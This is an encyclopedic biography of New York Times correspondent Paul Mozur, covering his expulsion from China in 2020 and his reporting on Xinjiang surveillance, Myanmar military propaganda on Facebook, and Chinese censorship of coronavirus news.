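# Paul Mozur: New York Times correspondent on technology and power in China and Asia

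## Career: Taiwan, mainland China, expulsion in 2020 and Taipei

Paul Mozur is an American journalist who writes about technology and political power in Asia, especially China. He covered China for The Wall Street Journal and then for The New York Times, and lived on the mainland until the Chinese government expelled him in 2020. He became the Times's global technology correspondent in January 2023. His three main subjects are police surveillance in China, online state censorship and propaganda, and, most recently, A.I. chips and the governments competing for them. His surveillance reporting has focused especially on Xinjiang, a western region that is home to the Uighurs and other mostly Muslim peoples. A.I. chips are the advanced processors, mostly designed by Nvidia, that train and run artificial intelligence systems. He did much of this work in teams.

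### First jobs and The Wall Street Journal

Little is publicly recorded about Mozur's education or any early reporting he did in Taiwan. The earliest firm date is 2007, when he began working as a journalist in Asia, according to his speaker biography on *Paul Mozur & Josh Chin*, the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's page for a 2020 event at New York University. The biography lists three employers before the Times, without dates: The Wall Street Journal, the English-language Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, and the Hong Kong magazine Far Eastern Economic Review. He speaks Mandarin.

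At the Journal, Mozur worked in Beijing under Carlos Tejada, who became the paper's China news editor there in 2011. Tejada later followed him to the Times, which hired him as Asia business editor in January 2016. *NY Times names Asia business editor* (Roush, 2016) reprints the staff announcement, in which the Times's business editor, Dean Murphy, quoted Mozur. Mozur called Tejada "the heart of the WSJ bureau" and recalled that he could stay jolly while leading a complete rewrite at midnight.

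In June 2020, Mozur told an online audience that the years under Hu Jintao, who led China until 2012, were "arguably a golden era" for reporting compared with those under his successor, Xi Jinping. He said that reporters had faced fewer restrictions and that he had been able to reach prominent figures and politicians. Taiwan News reported the remarks, based on an account by Radio Free Asia.

### Joining the Times during a visa dispute

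Mozur moved to the Times in about 2014, judging by a January 2023 staff memo in which two Times editors credited him with eight years of covering the business and politics of technology in Asia. This date assumes they counted only his years at the Times.

Mozur joined the Times at an awkward moment. In 2012 the Times and Bloomberg had each published investigations into the wealth of Chinese leaders' families, including the Times's reporting on the family of Wen Jiabao, then the premier. The Chinese authorities blocked both organizations' websites. Foreign journalists also need an official press card to live and report in mainland China, and they must get it before applying for a resident journalist's visa. Officials who dislike a newspaper's coverage can therefore quietly keep its reporters out by leaving their applications unanswered.

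This happened to Austin Ramzy, who left Time magazine for the Times in 2013. The Foreign Ministry never acted on his application, and he had to leave Beijing for Taiwan on January 30, 2014, reportedly to start a bureau there. He was the third Times journalist in 18 months to go without accreditation or a visa, after Chris Buckley, a veteran China reporter, and Philip Pan, whom the paper had picked to run its Beijing bureau. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body that monitors human rights there, describes the case in *New York Times Correspondent Leaves China in Latest Setback for Foreign Journalists* (2014). The ministry said Ramzy had broken the rules by failing to change his visa status between jobs. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of China called this disingenuous, since the rules were unclear and officials had not applied them to other journalists in a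 similar position. Jill Abramson, then the Times's executive editor, said Chinese officials had "pointedly objected" to articles on the ties between elite politics and the economy.

The dispute probably explains why Mozur did not go straight back to the mainland. A later Times biography lists Hong Kong, Shanghai and Seoul as his earlier bases, and in June 2020 he said he had returned to China about three years before. If the list is chronological, he spent his first Times years in Hong Kong and moved to Shanghai in about 2017.

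By his own account, the country had changed by the time he returned. He found the number of surveillance cameras unnerving and soon noticed plainclothes police officers following him. Someone also broke into his apartment, which he took as evidence that the authorities were watching him. By then, surveillance was one of his main subjects.

### The expulsion of March 2020

China expelled Mozur as part of an exchange of reprisals with the United States over each other's journalists. On February 18, 2020, the State Department designated five Chinese state media organizations as foreign missions, treating them as arms of the Chinese government. The next day, China's Foreign Ministry expelled three Wall Street Journal reporters, Josh Chin, Chao Deng and Philip Wen. The ministry cited an opinion column headlined "China Is the Real Sick Man of Asia", a phrase that recalled the country's domination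 by foreign powers in the 19th century. None of the three had written the column. Chinoy (2023) records in *Expulsion!*, an oral history based on interviews with the correspondents, that Journal staff also objected to the headline.

On March 2, the State Department then limited the five organizations to a combined 100 Chinese citizens working in the US, effective March 13. In *Institution of a Personnel Cap on Designated PRC Media Entities*, Secretary of State Pompeo (2020) justified the limit by citing years of surveillance, harassment and intimidation of foreign journalists in China. About 160 Chinese citizens were working for them in the US at the time, according to a senior official in a report by WGBH (2020).

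China responded two weeks later, early on March 18 in Beijing and still March 17 in the US. In the text published by the USC U.S.-China Institute, one clause required the China offices of the Times, the Journal, The Washington Post, Time and Voice of America to declare their staff, finances, operations and real estate in writing. Another clause, which ended Mozur's time in China, applied only to the three newspapers. It gave their American reporters whose press credentials were due to expire before the end of 2020 four days to notify the Foreign Ministry and ten days to hand back their cards. The ministry called the American limit "expulsion in all but name" and presented its own order as a response in kind.

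The ministry also barred the three papers' American staff from working as journalists in Hong Kong or Macau, a restriction that Hong Kong Free Press (2020) called unprecedented. Reporters who could not get into mainland China had long covered it from Hong Kong. The order ruled out the most obvious next location for Mozur, who had already worked there.

Counts of the people affected vary with the dates and cases they include. The U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Event Recording* (2020) counts 17 journalists from American newspapers between February and early June, including Mozur. In a 2024 study, the political scientists Matt DeButts and Jennifer Pan put the number at 19 for the spring of 2020, about half of the reporters the three papers had stationed in China.

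Mozur was covering the coronavirus when the order came. In February he and Buckley, who was reporting from Wuhan during the lockdown, had published a reconstruction of how the authorities' early decisions let the virus take hold. A week later Global Times, a state-affiliated tabloid, attacked the Times and Buckley by name. The order selected reporters by citizenship, employer and the expiry date of their press credentials, so it would have applied to Mozur whatever he had written. The choice of newspapers is therefore better evidence of a motive than his articles on the virus or Xinjiang. Chinoy's interviewees pointed out that the Times, the Journal and the Post were the American organizations with the money and staff for long investigations in China, while the ministry did not expel reporters from the American television networks. Ian Johnson, a Times writer who had to leave at the same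 time, thought the American limit had backfired by letting Beijing present the removal of these reporters as a reasonable reply.

Foreign news organizations hired their Chinese staff through the ministry's Diplomatic Service Bureau. The bureau also forced out two of the Times's researchers and its office manager, according to Steven Lee Myers, another of the expelled correspondents.

Before he left, Mozur made one last reporting trip, to the eastern province of Anhui. He told Chinoy that he wanted to write a positive story about how China had beaten the virus and how people felt after two months of lockdown. About ten secret police officers followed him and anyone with him. Whenever the reporters approached a shopkeeper or someone in a restaurant, an officer walked up and whispered to that person, who apologized and declined to talk. Mozur spent the rest of the trip trying to lose the officers.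 He would ride the subway for one stop and take a train back, which forced them to leave some of their group behind each time. Eventually only one officer was left, whom the reporters tried and failed to lose in a park. Mozur said it hardly mattered: "what the hell were we going to do anyway?"

### Taiwan, Seoul and the 2023 post

After his expulsion in 2020, Mozur moved to Taiwan, where the Times was reassigning some of its China staff. His work there on Chinese censorship of the early outbreak contributed to a Pulitzer Prize the following year, according to the 2023 memo. The Times's later biography lists Taipei as his current base and Seoul as a former one. He therefore most likely worked in Taiwan first, then in Seoul, then in Taipei again, though the dates of the Seoul posting are uncertain.

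Colleagues who left in the same weeks were gloomy about covering China from abroad. Gerry Shih of The Washington Post, who also went to Taiwan, told Chinoy that stories about ordinary life had "gone out the window" because nobody could describe life in China from Taiwan. Chin, who moved to Seoul, worried that coverage would become more polarized, since reporters outside the country could still do stories about political and economic conflict but not much else. Mozur's story about Anhui suggests that the contrast between reporting from inside and outside China was a little less sharp, since by the end of his time there he could not count on a shopkeeper talking to him.

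DeButts and Jennifer Pan tested whether the expulsions had changed the coverage. They compared more than 32,000 English-language news stories about China, published from January 2019 to November 2021 by the three papers and by outlets that had lost nobody. According to *Does Expelling Foreign Journalists Change News Coverage of China?*, a summary by the Stanford research center SCCEI, they found no significant change in how many stories began with a government action, in the tone or variety of sources, or in the amount of coverage. Newsrooms did change how they produced it. More stories carried several bylines or credited assistants, and DeButts and Pan suggest that outlets made up for lost access with online data and extra researchers. The findings are only partly reassuring, because a count of sources and a measure of tone can stay level while the street interviews that Shih and Chin were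 talking about disappear. The researchers also warn that the resilience may not last.

The Times built Mozur's next job around that kind of collaboration. *Mozur named global tech correspondent at NY Times* (Roush, 2023), published on January 18, 2023, contains the memo in which Ellen Pollock, the business editor, and Pui-Wing Tam, the technology editor, announced the appointment. Mozur would work with reporters across the paper's desks on technology's role in the most important world news, including its anti-democratic uses, the competition between countries to develop it, and its effects far from Silicon Valley. The editors also wanted him to help lead investigations into how governments use and abuse technology, working with the video and graphics teams and drawing on his experience with leaked databases. He had already been writing about Russian internet censorship and the Taliban's use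 of social media, so the new title partly recognized that his reporting had expanded beyond Asia.

In September 2025 he still held the post and was living in Taipei, according to the biographical note in The New York Times' *5 Takeaways From The Times's Investigation Into 2 Giant Deals Involving Trump* (2025), an article he wrote with three colleagues about a cryptocurrency deal and a planned sale of A.I. chips to the United Arab Emirates. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan condemns China over expulsion of NYT reporter after Lai interview* (2026) reports that China expelled another Times correspondent, this one from Beijing, in May 2026 after the paper interviewed Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te.

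### Pulitzer staff entries and finalists

All of Mozur's Pulitzer recognition has come through team entries. A newsroom can submit work for a Pulitzer Prize under the names of individual reporters or under its own name, as a staff entry. If a staff entry wins, the prize goes to the staff or the paper, not to each reporter. In each category, a jury nominates a few entries, usually three, and the Pulitzer board normally chooses the winner from among them. Nominated entries that do not win are finalists. The public service prize, a gold medal, always goes to a news organization.

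Mozur worked on two Pulitzer Prize finalists and one winner, according to his biography at International Policy Digest, an online magazine. The 2019 finalist examined how Facebook let misinformation spread, and Mozur's contribution to the Times's coverage of the company was about the Myanmar military. This is probably the entry that USENIX's biography of his colleague Jennifer Valentino-DeVries lists under national reporting. The 2020 finalist was the Times's work on the camps and surveillance in Xinjiang. In 2021 the paper won the public service prize for its coronavirus coverage, to which Mozur had contributed reporting on Chinese censorship.

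Short biographies tend to simplify Mozur's Pulitzer record. The U.S.-Asia Law Institute introduced him in 2020 as "twice named a Pulitzer Prize finalist", while International Policy Digest says more precisely that he was on the teams behind the entries.

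## Reporting on police surveillance in Xinjiang and the rest of China

Mozur wrote or co-wrote three of the articles in the Times staff entry on the detention and surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang, a finalist for the 2020 Pulitzer Prize for international reporting. The Pulitzer web page for the entry, *Finalist*, reprints them with work by Sui-Lee Wee, Amy Qin, Austin Ramzy and Chris Buckley. The prize went to another Times entry, on Vladimir Putin's efforts to project Russian power abroad.

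The reporting began with cameras in ordinary Chinese cities. In PBS's *Paul Mozur on How China is Using Tech Against its Own People* (2019), Mozur said towers of cameras had appeared at many intersections over the previous five or six years. The Times asked what the police did with the footage, which led it to Xinjiang and to police forces elsewhere.

Mozur's early findings were fairly skeptical. Mozur (2018), in *Inside China's Dystopian Dreams*, described a country with about 200 million surveillance cameras whose ambitions exceeded its abilities. Police in Zhengzhou had shown off glasses with facial recognition, software that matches a face to a stored identity, but the glasses worked only if the person stood still for several seconds. A heroin smuggler still confessed after officers told him the glasses would reveal everything about him. In Xiangyang, a billboard that shamed jaywalkers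 ran five or six days behind because people still checked the matches by hand. Mozur called the national system a "digital patchwork" and argued that it could control people if they merely believed it worked.

### How the system in Kashgar works

Surveillance was much more thorough in Xinjiang. Buckley and Mozur's *How China Uses High-Tech Surveillance to Subdue Minorities* (The New York Times, May 22, 2019) described a police platform in Kashgar, a city of 720,000 people, about 85 percent of them Uighur. The China Electronics Technology Corporation (C.E.T.C.), a state-run defense manufacturer, developed the platform. One of the company's engineers wrote that it applied military cyber systems to civilian security.

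Much of the data comes from checkpoints that look like toll plazas. At one in Kashgar, drivers and passengers, nearly all Uighur, got out of their vehicles, walked through automated gates and swiped their identity cards while a machine photographed them. Smaller checkpoints stand at banks, parks, schools, gas stations and mosques. Residents also need their cards to buy knives, gasoline, phones and even sugar, and a 2017 dissertation with screenshots of the system showed that these purchases go into a police database. Guards wave Han Chinese, foreign visitors and Uighur officials with passes through separate "green channels", so the system collects far more data about Muslims than about their Han neighbors.

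Police officers add their own observations through a phone app. Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse engineered the app from January 2018 to February 2019, taking the software apart to learn how it works, and the Times examined it too. An officer can report that someone has stopped using a smartphone, avoids the front door or has put gas in another person's car. Long trips abroad and "unusual" electricity use can also count as suspicious. Once the police tag someone as a threat, the system can send an alarm whenever that person tries to leave the neighborhood or enters a public place. The program also helped the authorities choose people to investigate or send to the camps.

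### Where the numbers came from

C.E.T.C. said its Kashgar platform drew on databases with 68 billion records. A Times reporter saw the figure in a demonstration at an industry fair in the eastern city of Wuzhen in late 2017. A technician pulled up details of a woman whom police had stopped on a highway, including her address, education, family ties and recent visits to a hotel and an internet cafe. The demonstration was a simulation, and the total needs to be treated with care because it is a vendor's claim. It works out at about 94,000 records per resident, which suggests that most are single events such as a card swipe. Buckley and Mozur compared the total with the 19 million records in the F.B.I.'s background check system, but the comparison means little if one database logs movements and the other holds criminal records.

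The figures for Urumqi, the regional capital, are better evidence of a system in daily use. Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher, found a database that SenseNets, a Chinese surveillance company, had left unsecured online. The Times examined the database, which held facial recognition records and identity card scans for about 2.5 million people, mostly in Urumqi, a city of about 3.5 million. According to Gevers, a network of about 10,000 checkpoints there made more than six million identifications in 24 hours. That is roughly 600 per checkpoint, which is plausible for a busy entrance, but the figures don't show how many of the identifications were correct.

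Internal security spending in Xinjiang reached nearly $8.4 billion in 2017, six times the 2012 level. Buckley and Mozur gave no source for this figure, though they quoted Adrian Zenz, an independent researcher who has studied the region's security budgets. The figure also includes personnel and the camps, so it is a better measure of the size of the crackdown than of the power of the software. Hikvision, a camera maker about 42 percent owned by C.E.T.C., had won at least $290 million in Xinjiang contracts.

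### Did the reporting overstate the technology?

Some researchers thought American journalists were exaggerating Chinese surveillance. *Surveillance in China will affect you* (Hurst, 2019) quotes Shazeda Ahmed, who called American depictions of China's social credit system "wildly off-base". That system, which among other things bars people on certain blacklists from booking flights, is a different program from the surveillance in Kashgar. But the same complaint could apply to the Kashgar article, which opens with a "God's-eye view" of the city taken from C.E.T.C.'s own demonstration.

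Later, the article describes the system's limits. Dust and poor lighting hampered the cameras, and a study in a journal linked to the Ministry of Public Security found that even the best systems could be right less than 20 percent of the time. A technician who had worked on police computers in Xinjiang said that surveillance centers needed hundreds of people to watch the video, and that officers outside the cities often could not operate the equipment. The databases were not fully connected. Hundreds of thousands of police officers, officials and neighborhood monitors still gathered and entered the data, and Zenz warned against understating how much manpower this took. Surveillance across China also relies on people, and WBUR's *Inside China's citizen spy network* (2024) cites estimates of up to 16 million civilian informants.

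The system was also expensive. Yengisar, a county in the Kashgar area, reported a "huge shortfall" from security spending and about $150 million in previously undeclared debt. Xinjiang's leaders told officials to find the money anyway.

The Chinese government replied that the surveillance had improved security and that the camps were job training centers. Hikvision denied "any inappropriate actions in Xinjiang", and C.E.T.C. declined to comment. None of them argued that the technology was weaker than the Times had reported, and the government's claim of improved security depends on the technology being effective. The charge of overstatement seems fair for the article's opening scene but not for the article as a whole.

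### Software that picks out Uighurs

Five weeks earlier, Mozur had reported that police outside Xinjiang were using facial recognition to look for Uighurs. He based this on interviews with five people with direct knowledge of the systems, as well as police databases, procurement documents and company advertising. Experts told him it was the first known case of a government intentionally using artificial intelligence for racial profiling.

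Engineers train this kind of software on thousands of labeled photographs of Uighurs and non-Uighurs until it can sort new faces into the two groups without identifying each person. CloudWalk, a Chinese start-up, advertised a system that would alert the police if a neighborhood went from one Uighur resident to six within 20 days. Documents show that almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought such technology since 2018, though the police did not always get what they sought.

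A database from the city of Sanmenxia, generated by software from Yitu, another start-up, provided evidence of actual use. It recorded more than 500,000 attempts to identify residents over about a month in early 2019. Each entry had a field called "rec_uygur", set to 1 when the software classified the face as Uighur, which happened 2,834 times. Nobody knows how many of these classifications were correct. If the software had mislabeled one in 200 non-Uighur faces, it would have produced about 2,500 false hits. The police could check the stored photographs. Whatever the error rate, the field leaves little doubt that the software was meant to identify Uighurs.

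SenseTime said that its "relevant teams" were not aware of anyone using its technology for profiling, and Megvii said it was not interested in "monitoring groups". Yitu, CloudWalk and the Ministry of Public Security did not respond. One of Mozur's sources said that Hikvision had sold a similar tool and started to withdraw it in 2018. In a Twitter thread quoted in The China Project's *'Automated racism'* (2019), Mozur called the ethnic profiling "a massive ethical leap for AI" and noted that the police also screened for drug users, petitioners and people with mental illness.

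In December 2019, Wee and Mozur reported on a related project in Tumxuk, a town in Xinjiang. Scientists working with the police had studied DNA from 612 Uighurs there to learn how to draw a face from a genetic sample. The results were good enough only to narrow a search. Tang Kun, a geneticist named as an author of the research, told them, "you overestimate how genius the Chinese police is". The reporters could not check whether the donors had consented, because the police kept them from interviewing residents. Government minders also followed them and made them delete photographs and recordings. A local health official denied that the town's free medical checks collected DNA. Springer Nature, which had published one of the studies, said it would add notes of concern to earlier papers involving vulnerable groups.

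### Predicting crimes and protests

By 2022 China had expelled Mozur from the mainland, and he relied more on documents. *'An Invisible Cage'* (Mozur, Xiao and Liu, 2022) used hundreds of procurement records to investigate software that was supposed to warn the police of crimes and protests in advance. Many of the records came from ChinaFile, an online magazine that had spent years collecting them from government websites. Muyi Xiao, a visual investigations journalist at the Times, had once worked at ChinaFile, according to *Chinese Censorship and Surveillance in a Moment of Unrest* (Hendrix, 2022).

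Most of this "prediction" consisted of police putting people they distrusted on a blacklist of "key persons" and choosing what should set off an alarm. With a Yitu product, they could fill in a menu to get a warning when two people with a history of drug use checked into the same hotel, or when four with a history of protest entered the same park. In Zhouning, a rural county, police bought 439 cameras and put nine outside the homes of people with mental illness. Some systems also had a "red list" of people to ignore, which, according to one document, was reserved for government officials.

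A Hikvision system in the port city of Tianjin came closer to forecasting. It scored petitioners, people who take complaints about local officials to higher authorities, on how likely they were to travel to Beijing. The score was based on their relationships, past trips and personal circumstances, and rose if they had low social status or had suffered a major tragedy. The police planned to use the data to train machine-learning models. IPVM, a surveillance industry publication, supplied the documents. Hikvision declined to comment on the system, and the ministry did not respond.

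Mozur and colleagues called these technologies "largely unproven" and pointed out that they are hard to test, because if the police stop someone before a protest, nobody can know whether that person would have protested. They also interviewed Zhang Yuqiao, a 74-year-old petitioner who evaded surveillance and reached Beijing by switching off his phone, paying cash, buying train tickets to the wrong destination and hiring drivers to avoid checkpoints. Officers now come to his house whenever he turns off his phone.

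### Mozur's view of how well it works

A month after that article, Mozur discussed the subject at CSIS, a Washington think tank. In the transcript, *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China* (2022), he said there was little good data on how the systems performed in practice. "Some police are extremely effective at this," he said. "Some are terrible at it." He expected Shanghai and Hangzhou to be far ahead of poorer places, where it might take a big protest to make the police use what they had bought. Superiors also judged officers on how fast they answered alarms, so the software was in a way used to monitor the police too.

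The economists David Yang and Noam Yuchtman presented some evidence at the same event that the purchases do reduce unrest. They combined data on about 10,000 artificial intelligence contracts from local police agencies and about 10,000 episodes of unrest since 2014. Good weather normally brings more people out to protest, but it had much less effect where the police had already bought a lot of this technology. Purchases by other government departments made no such difference. But the police were also buying better cameras and moving officers to desk jobs in the same period, so the whole upgrade may explain the reduction, rather than facial recognition alone.

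Mozur said China's political system and bureaucracy made its surveillance possible, and he did not think the technology was the main problem. Apart from facial recognition, he said, most of it "isn't all that difficult". He wanted stronger democratic institutions as protection, and suggested that cameras could backfire on governments when footage of official abuses leaked. He also accepted that the police used the systems effectively against ordinary crime, which kept many people happy with the systems until they had a grievance of their own. Josh Chin and Liza Lin, who covered the same subject for The Wall Street Journal, went further in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Josh Chin and Liza Lin* (2022), calling it a misconception that digital surveillance is about oppression.

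### The American suppliers

The Times had reported some American connections to the surveillance, including Qualcomm's investment in SenseTime and Thermo Fisher's DNA equipment. A later Associated Press article, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), reported that American companies had largely designed and built the Chinese system over 25 years. In 2009, for example, IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese defense contractor, on the main national policing network.

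*How the AP uncovered US big tech's role in China's digital police* (Kang, 2025) describes the three-year investigation. Its sources included classified blueprints from a whistleblower, more than 4,000 procurement bids from ChinaFile, and over 20,000 leaked emails from Landasoft, a Chinese company that had resold IBM's i2 police software. Landasoft then copied i2, and its version powered the Xinjiang policing program behind the app that Human Rights Watch had studied. Buckley and Mozur had identified C.E.T.C. as the maker of the app and the Kashgar platform. The emails add Landasoft as a second supplier, but it is unclear how the two companies divided the work.

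The emails and interviews also give the best evidence so far of what happened when the technology failed. Landasoft engineers rushed to fix a bug so that the police could release hundreds of people whom the software had wrongly rated high-risk. A former officer found that cameras often misidentified people, but officers acted on the results anyway. Superiors told them that "computers cannot lie", according to Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the Xinjiang government. The program flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of 2017. Ramzy and Buckley had already reported, from leaked party bulletins, that officials sent 15,683 "suspicious persons" to camps in southern Xinjiang in the week of June 19 that year. If these figures describe the same week, about two-thirds of those flagged went to a camp.

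IBM said it had cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, had no record of i2 sales to Xinjiang's police and had complied with the law. The Xinjiang government said it used surveillance against terrorism and crime and did not target any ethnic group, a denial that is hard to reconcile with the green channels at its checkpoints. The Pulitzer Prizes (2026) gave the international reporting award to Dake Kang, Garance Burke, Byron Tau and Aniruddha Ghosal, with Yael Grauer as a contributor, for an investigation that also followed the tools back to the United States, where the Border Patrol used them secretly.

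## Reporting on state censorship and propaganda online

In 2018, Mozur wrote about police cameras in China and investigated how Myanmar's military used Facebook. Over the next three years, he and his colleagues reported on China's censorship of coronavirus news and its fake accounts on American platforms. They found strong evidence of what officials and soldiers did, but whether any of it changed people's minds is harder to establish and still mostly unknown.

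### The Myanmar military on Facebook

On October 15, 2018, Mozur reported that Myanmar's military had been running a covert propaganda operation on Facebook for about five years. In 2017 the military had launched what it called clearance operations against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. A United Nations-commissioned fact-finding mission concluded in September 2018 that more than 10,000 people had been killed, and called for members of the military to be prosecuted for genocide.

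Douek (2018), in *Facebook's Role in the Genocide in Myanmar*, outlines the operation. As many as 700 people worked on it in shifts. They set up pages with no visible connection to the military, many of them about celebrities or entertainment, and built up large followings. Then they flooded the pages with hate propaganda and false news. The aim was to stir up ethnic tension and make people feel vulnerable, so that they would look to the military for protection. Some officers had learned psychological warfare techniques in Russia.

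Mozur's sources were former military officials, researchers and civilian officials in Myanmar, according to The Forward's *Facebook Campaigns Are Inciting Genocide In Myanmar*, so the figure of 700 appears to be an upper estimate from interviews, not a count from military records.

Facebook's own investigation supported the main claim. On the day the story appeared, the company removed 13 pages and 10 accounts that it had traced to the military, and thanked the Times for information that had helped it find them. The pages had names like "Beauty and Classic" and "Young Female Teachers". In August, Facebook (2018) had already banned 20 people and organizations, including the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and removed 46 pages that covertly pushed the military's messages. In December it removed another 425. The Times's information thus contributed to the removal of 13 of the 484 covert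 pages that Facebook took down that year, though about 1.35 million people followed at least one of those 13.

Facebook admitted in August that it had been "too slow to act", and the UN mission called its response "slow and ineffective". The company planned to have 100 Burmese content moderators by the end of the year, which Douek compared unfavorably with the 700 people on the other side.

Better technical evidence came much later. Progressive Voice's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) reproduces the findings of UN investigators who studied 43 pages and concluded that they formed a single network with clear ties to the military. The pages often shared creators or administrators and posted from the same internet addresses, and several sometimes posted identical material within minutes of each other. The investigators also concluded that the military was promoting hatred of the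 Rohingya during the 2017 operations, which is close to what Mozur's sources had told him.

It is unclear how much the propaganda mattered. Mozur wrote on Twitter that researchers estimated two-thirds of the hate speech on Facebook in Myanmar began with the military. Douek doubted that anyone could work out how much of the remaining third would have existed without the military's encouragement. The UN mission had "no doubt" that hate speech had raised tensions and could make people more receptive to calls for violence, but it still asked for an independent study of Facebook's part. The military planned and carried out the attacks itself, and might have done so without using Facebook. The propaganda may have had more influence on how the public reacted than on whether the attacks happened.

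The story complicated the argument over Facebook's responsibility. Critics had mostly blamed the company for ignoring years of warnings. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer then at Stanford, pointed out that a flaw in a platform's design calls for a different response from deliberate exploitation by an outsider. In December 2021, Facebook (2021) extended its ban on the military to the businesses the military controls. Hate speech continued after the removals. Between August 2025 and July 2026, Human Rights Myanmar found 232 Facebook posts that met its definition of "actionable hate speech".

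According to Long Island University's *LIU Announces Winners of 70th Annual George Polk Awards in Journalism*, the Times staff won the Polk award for national reporting for its wider coverage of social media companies, which included the Myanmar story. The coverage also won the investigative category of the 2019 Gerald Loeb Awards, which honor business journalism. UCLA Anderson School of Management (2019), which runs the Loebs, named ten reporters, including Mozur.

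The coverage was also a finalist for the 2019 Pulitzer Prize for national reporting, as a staff entry with contributions from Carole Cadwalladr of The Observer in London. The staff of The Wall Street Journal won. The finalist citation is about misinformation and Cambridge Analytica, the firm that took the data of 50 million people, but does not mention Myanmar. The Pulitzer Prizes list the nominated articles only by date, but one is from October 16, 2018, the day after the Myanmar story came out, so the story was probably in the entry.

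### How China censored news of the coronavirus

In December 2020 Mozur, by then in Taiwan, and Raymond Zhong, another of the expelled Times correspondents, published *No 'Negative' News* with Aaron Krolik of the Times and Jeff Kao, a computational journalist at the American nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. They used thousands of internal documents to reconstruct how Chinese officials had censored and managed online discussion of the outbreak (Zhong, Mozur et al., 2020).

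According to *Leaked Documents Show How China’s Army of Paid Internet Trolls Helped Censor the Coronavirus*, co-publisher ProPublica's edition, the material included more than 3,200 directives and 1,800 memos and other files from offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, in the eastern city of Hangzhou. It also included files and computer code from Urun Big Data Services, a company that sells opinion-management software to local governments. A hacker group calling itself CCP Unmasked supplied all the material.

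The group's name makes its agenda obvious, so the reporters had to consider forgery. They verified many of the documents, but not all. China Digital Times, a website that tracks Chinese internet controls, had separately obtained some of them. These matches make large-scale forgery unlikely, but the hackers may have left documents out. The regulator and Urun did not respond to requests for comment.

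The earliest coronavirus orders in the files date from the first week of January 2020. News sites had to use only government-published material and avoid comparisons with SARS, the outbreak that began in 2002. Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion* (2020) found that YY, a Chinese live-streaming platform, had already started blocking phrases such as "Unknown Wuhan Pneumonia" on December 31, 2019. This finding also confirms that the censorship was real without relying on the hackers.

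Later directives specified which links should appear on a site's home screen, for how many hours, and which headlines should be in bold. News outlets were to avoid "incurable" and "fatal" in headlines and "lockdown" in reports on travel restrictions. They also had to play down donations of medical supplies from abroad, partly because officials feared a backlash overseas that would disrupt China's purchases.

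#### One order: the death of Li Wenliang

Li Wenliang was a Wuhan doctor whom police had threatened after he warned about the virus. News of his death spread early on February 7, 2020, and set off grief and anger across Chinese social media. An order on how to handle the news soon circulated in chat rooms, and Global Voices' *Coronavirus death of whistleblower Li Wenliang sets Chinese social media on fire* (2020) published its Chinese text the same day.

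The order required news sites to control their sources strictly and barred them from using reports by independent writers, sending pop-up alerts, adding commentary or sensationalizing the death. Comment sections had to stay calm. Platforms could not create topic pages about Li, and had to remove the story from their trending lists "gradually" while policing harmful information. The gradual removal was probably meant to be discreet, since users would have noticed if the most discussed name in the country had vanished at once but could mistake a slow decline for fading interest.

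The bans on alerts and the gradual removal from trending lists match what ProPublica describes in the Hangzhou files. China Digital Times (2025) republished another directive from the same day, which allowed sites to carry only reports by CCTV, the state broadcaster. China Digital Times' *Minitrue Diary, February 6, 2020* warns that the wording of leaked directives may be inexact, since officials sometimes give them orally, and that some directives apply only locally. Inexact wording is less of a problem for the Hangzhou documents, which are the regulator's own files, but they still show mainly how one city's offices worked.

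The regulator's gag order backfired when it leaked onto Weibo, a platform similar to Twitter, and made people angrier. Thousands left comments on Li's account. The regulator then had to allow some mourning, but directives told local offices to watch for pictures of candles, people in masks and all-black images. One directive cited a tearful video interview with Li's mother as an example of material exploiting his death. The police detained several people who had formed groups to archive deleted posts.

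#### Paid commenters

Officials also had commenters post online in large numbers. Instructions issued after Li's death told commenters to hide their identities, avoid "crude patriotism" and be "sleek and silent in achieving results". Urun made an app for this work. A commenter received a task, posted from a personal social media account and uploaded a screenshot as proof. One document gave the rates in the southern city of Guangzhou: $25 for an original post of more than 400 characters, 40 cents for flagging a negative comment and one cent for a repost. Urun also made a training game in which a red team and a blue team competed to write the more popular posts.

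The documents are good evidence of orders, prices and procedures but poor evidence of results. Officials in one Hangzhou district reported that their workers' comments had drawn more than 40,000 views, "effectively eliminating city residents' panic". That was a small number in a city of more than ten million, and local officials had an incentive to impress their superiors. Anger over Li seemed to fade by the end of February, but it might have faded anyway. ProPublica cautioned that nobody may ever know whether a freer flow of information would have prevented the pandemic.

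Officials themselves were not sure they had succeeded. The China Project's *More than just censorship* (2020) notes that an internal report on web users' "emotional response" to Li's death had leaked as early as February. In late May, the regulator learned that confidential reports on public opinion had appeared online and ordered its offices to delete their copies.

#### The 2021 Pulitzer Prize

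The censorship story was part of the Times's winning entry for the 2021 Pulitzer Prize for public service. ProPublica's staff biography *Jeff Kao* says so, and the journalism institute Poynter (2021) includes the story in its description of the winning work. A Times staff memo reprinted by Talking Biz News credits Zhong with a share in the prize for the same reporting.

But the prize went to the paper for all of its pandemic coverage. The citation in The Pulitzer Prizes' *2021 Pulitzer Prizes* (2021) praises work that exposed inequality and government failures "in the U.S. and beyond" and gave communities data they lacked. Columbia University's *Dozens of Columbians Received Pulitzers and Contributed to Prize-Winning Works* (2021) lists several other parts of the entry, including a video from a New York hospital, a podcast episode and databases of cases and nursing-home deaths. The censorship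 story is the only one of Mozur's that any of these accounts mentions as part of the entry. None of them lists the whole entry, so it may also have included his and Chris Buckley's February 2020 reconstruction of the early outbreak.

### China's fake accounts on Western platforms

China bans Facebook and Twitter at home, but its officials and state media use both to reach foreigners. In 2021 Mozur, Zhong, Krolik and Kao were part of a larger Times and ProPublica team that investigated the covert side of this effort. One project began when reporters noticed similarities among dozens of selfie videos in which Uighurs described happy lives in Xinjiang. They collected more than 5,000 of these videos. A man who had appeared in one said the local propaganda department had arranged it, and reporters found government workers in Xinjiang organizing similar campaigns. According to ProPublica, officials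 collected videos, often against people's will, and networks of automated accounts, state media and diplomats then spread them abroad. After publication, Twitter and YouTube removed many of the accounts the reporters had identified.

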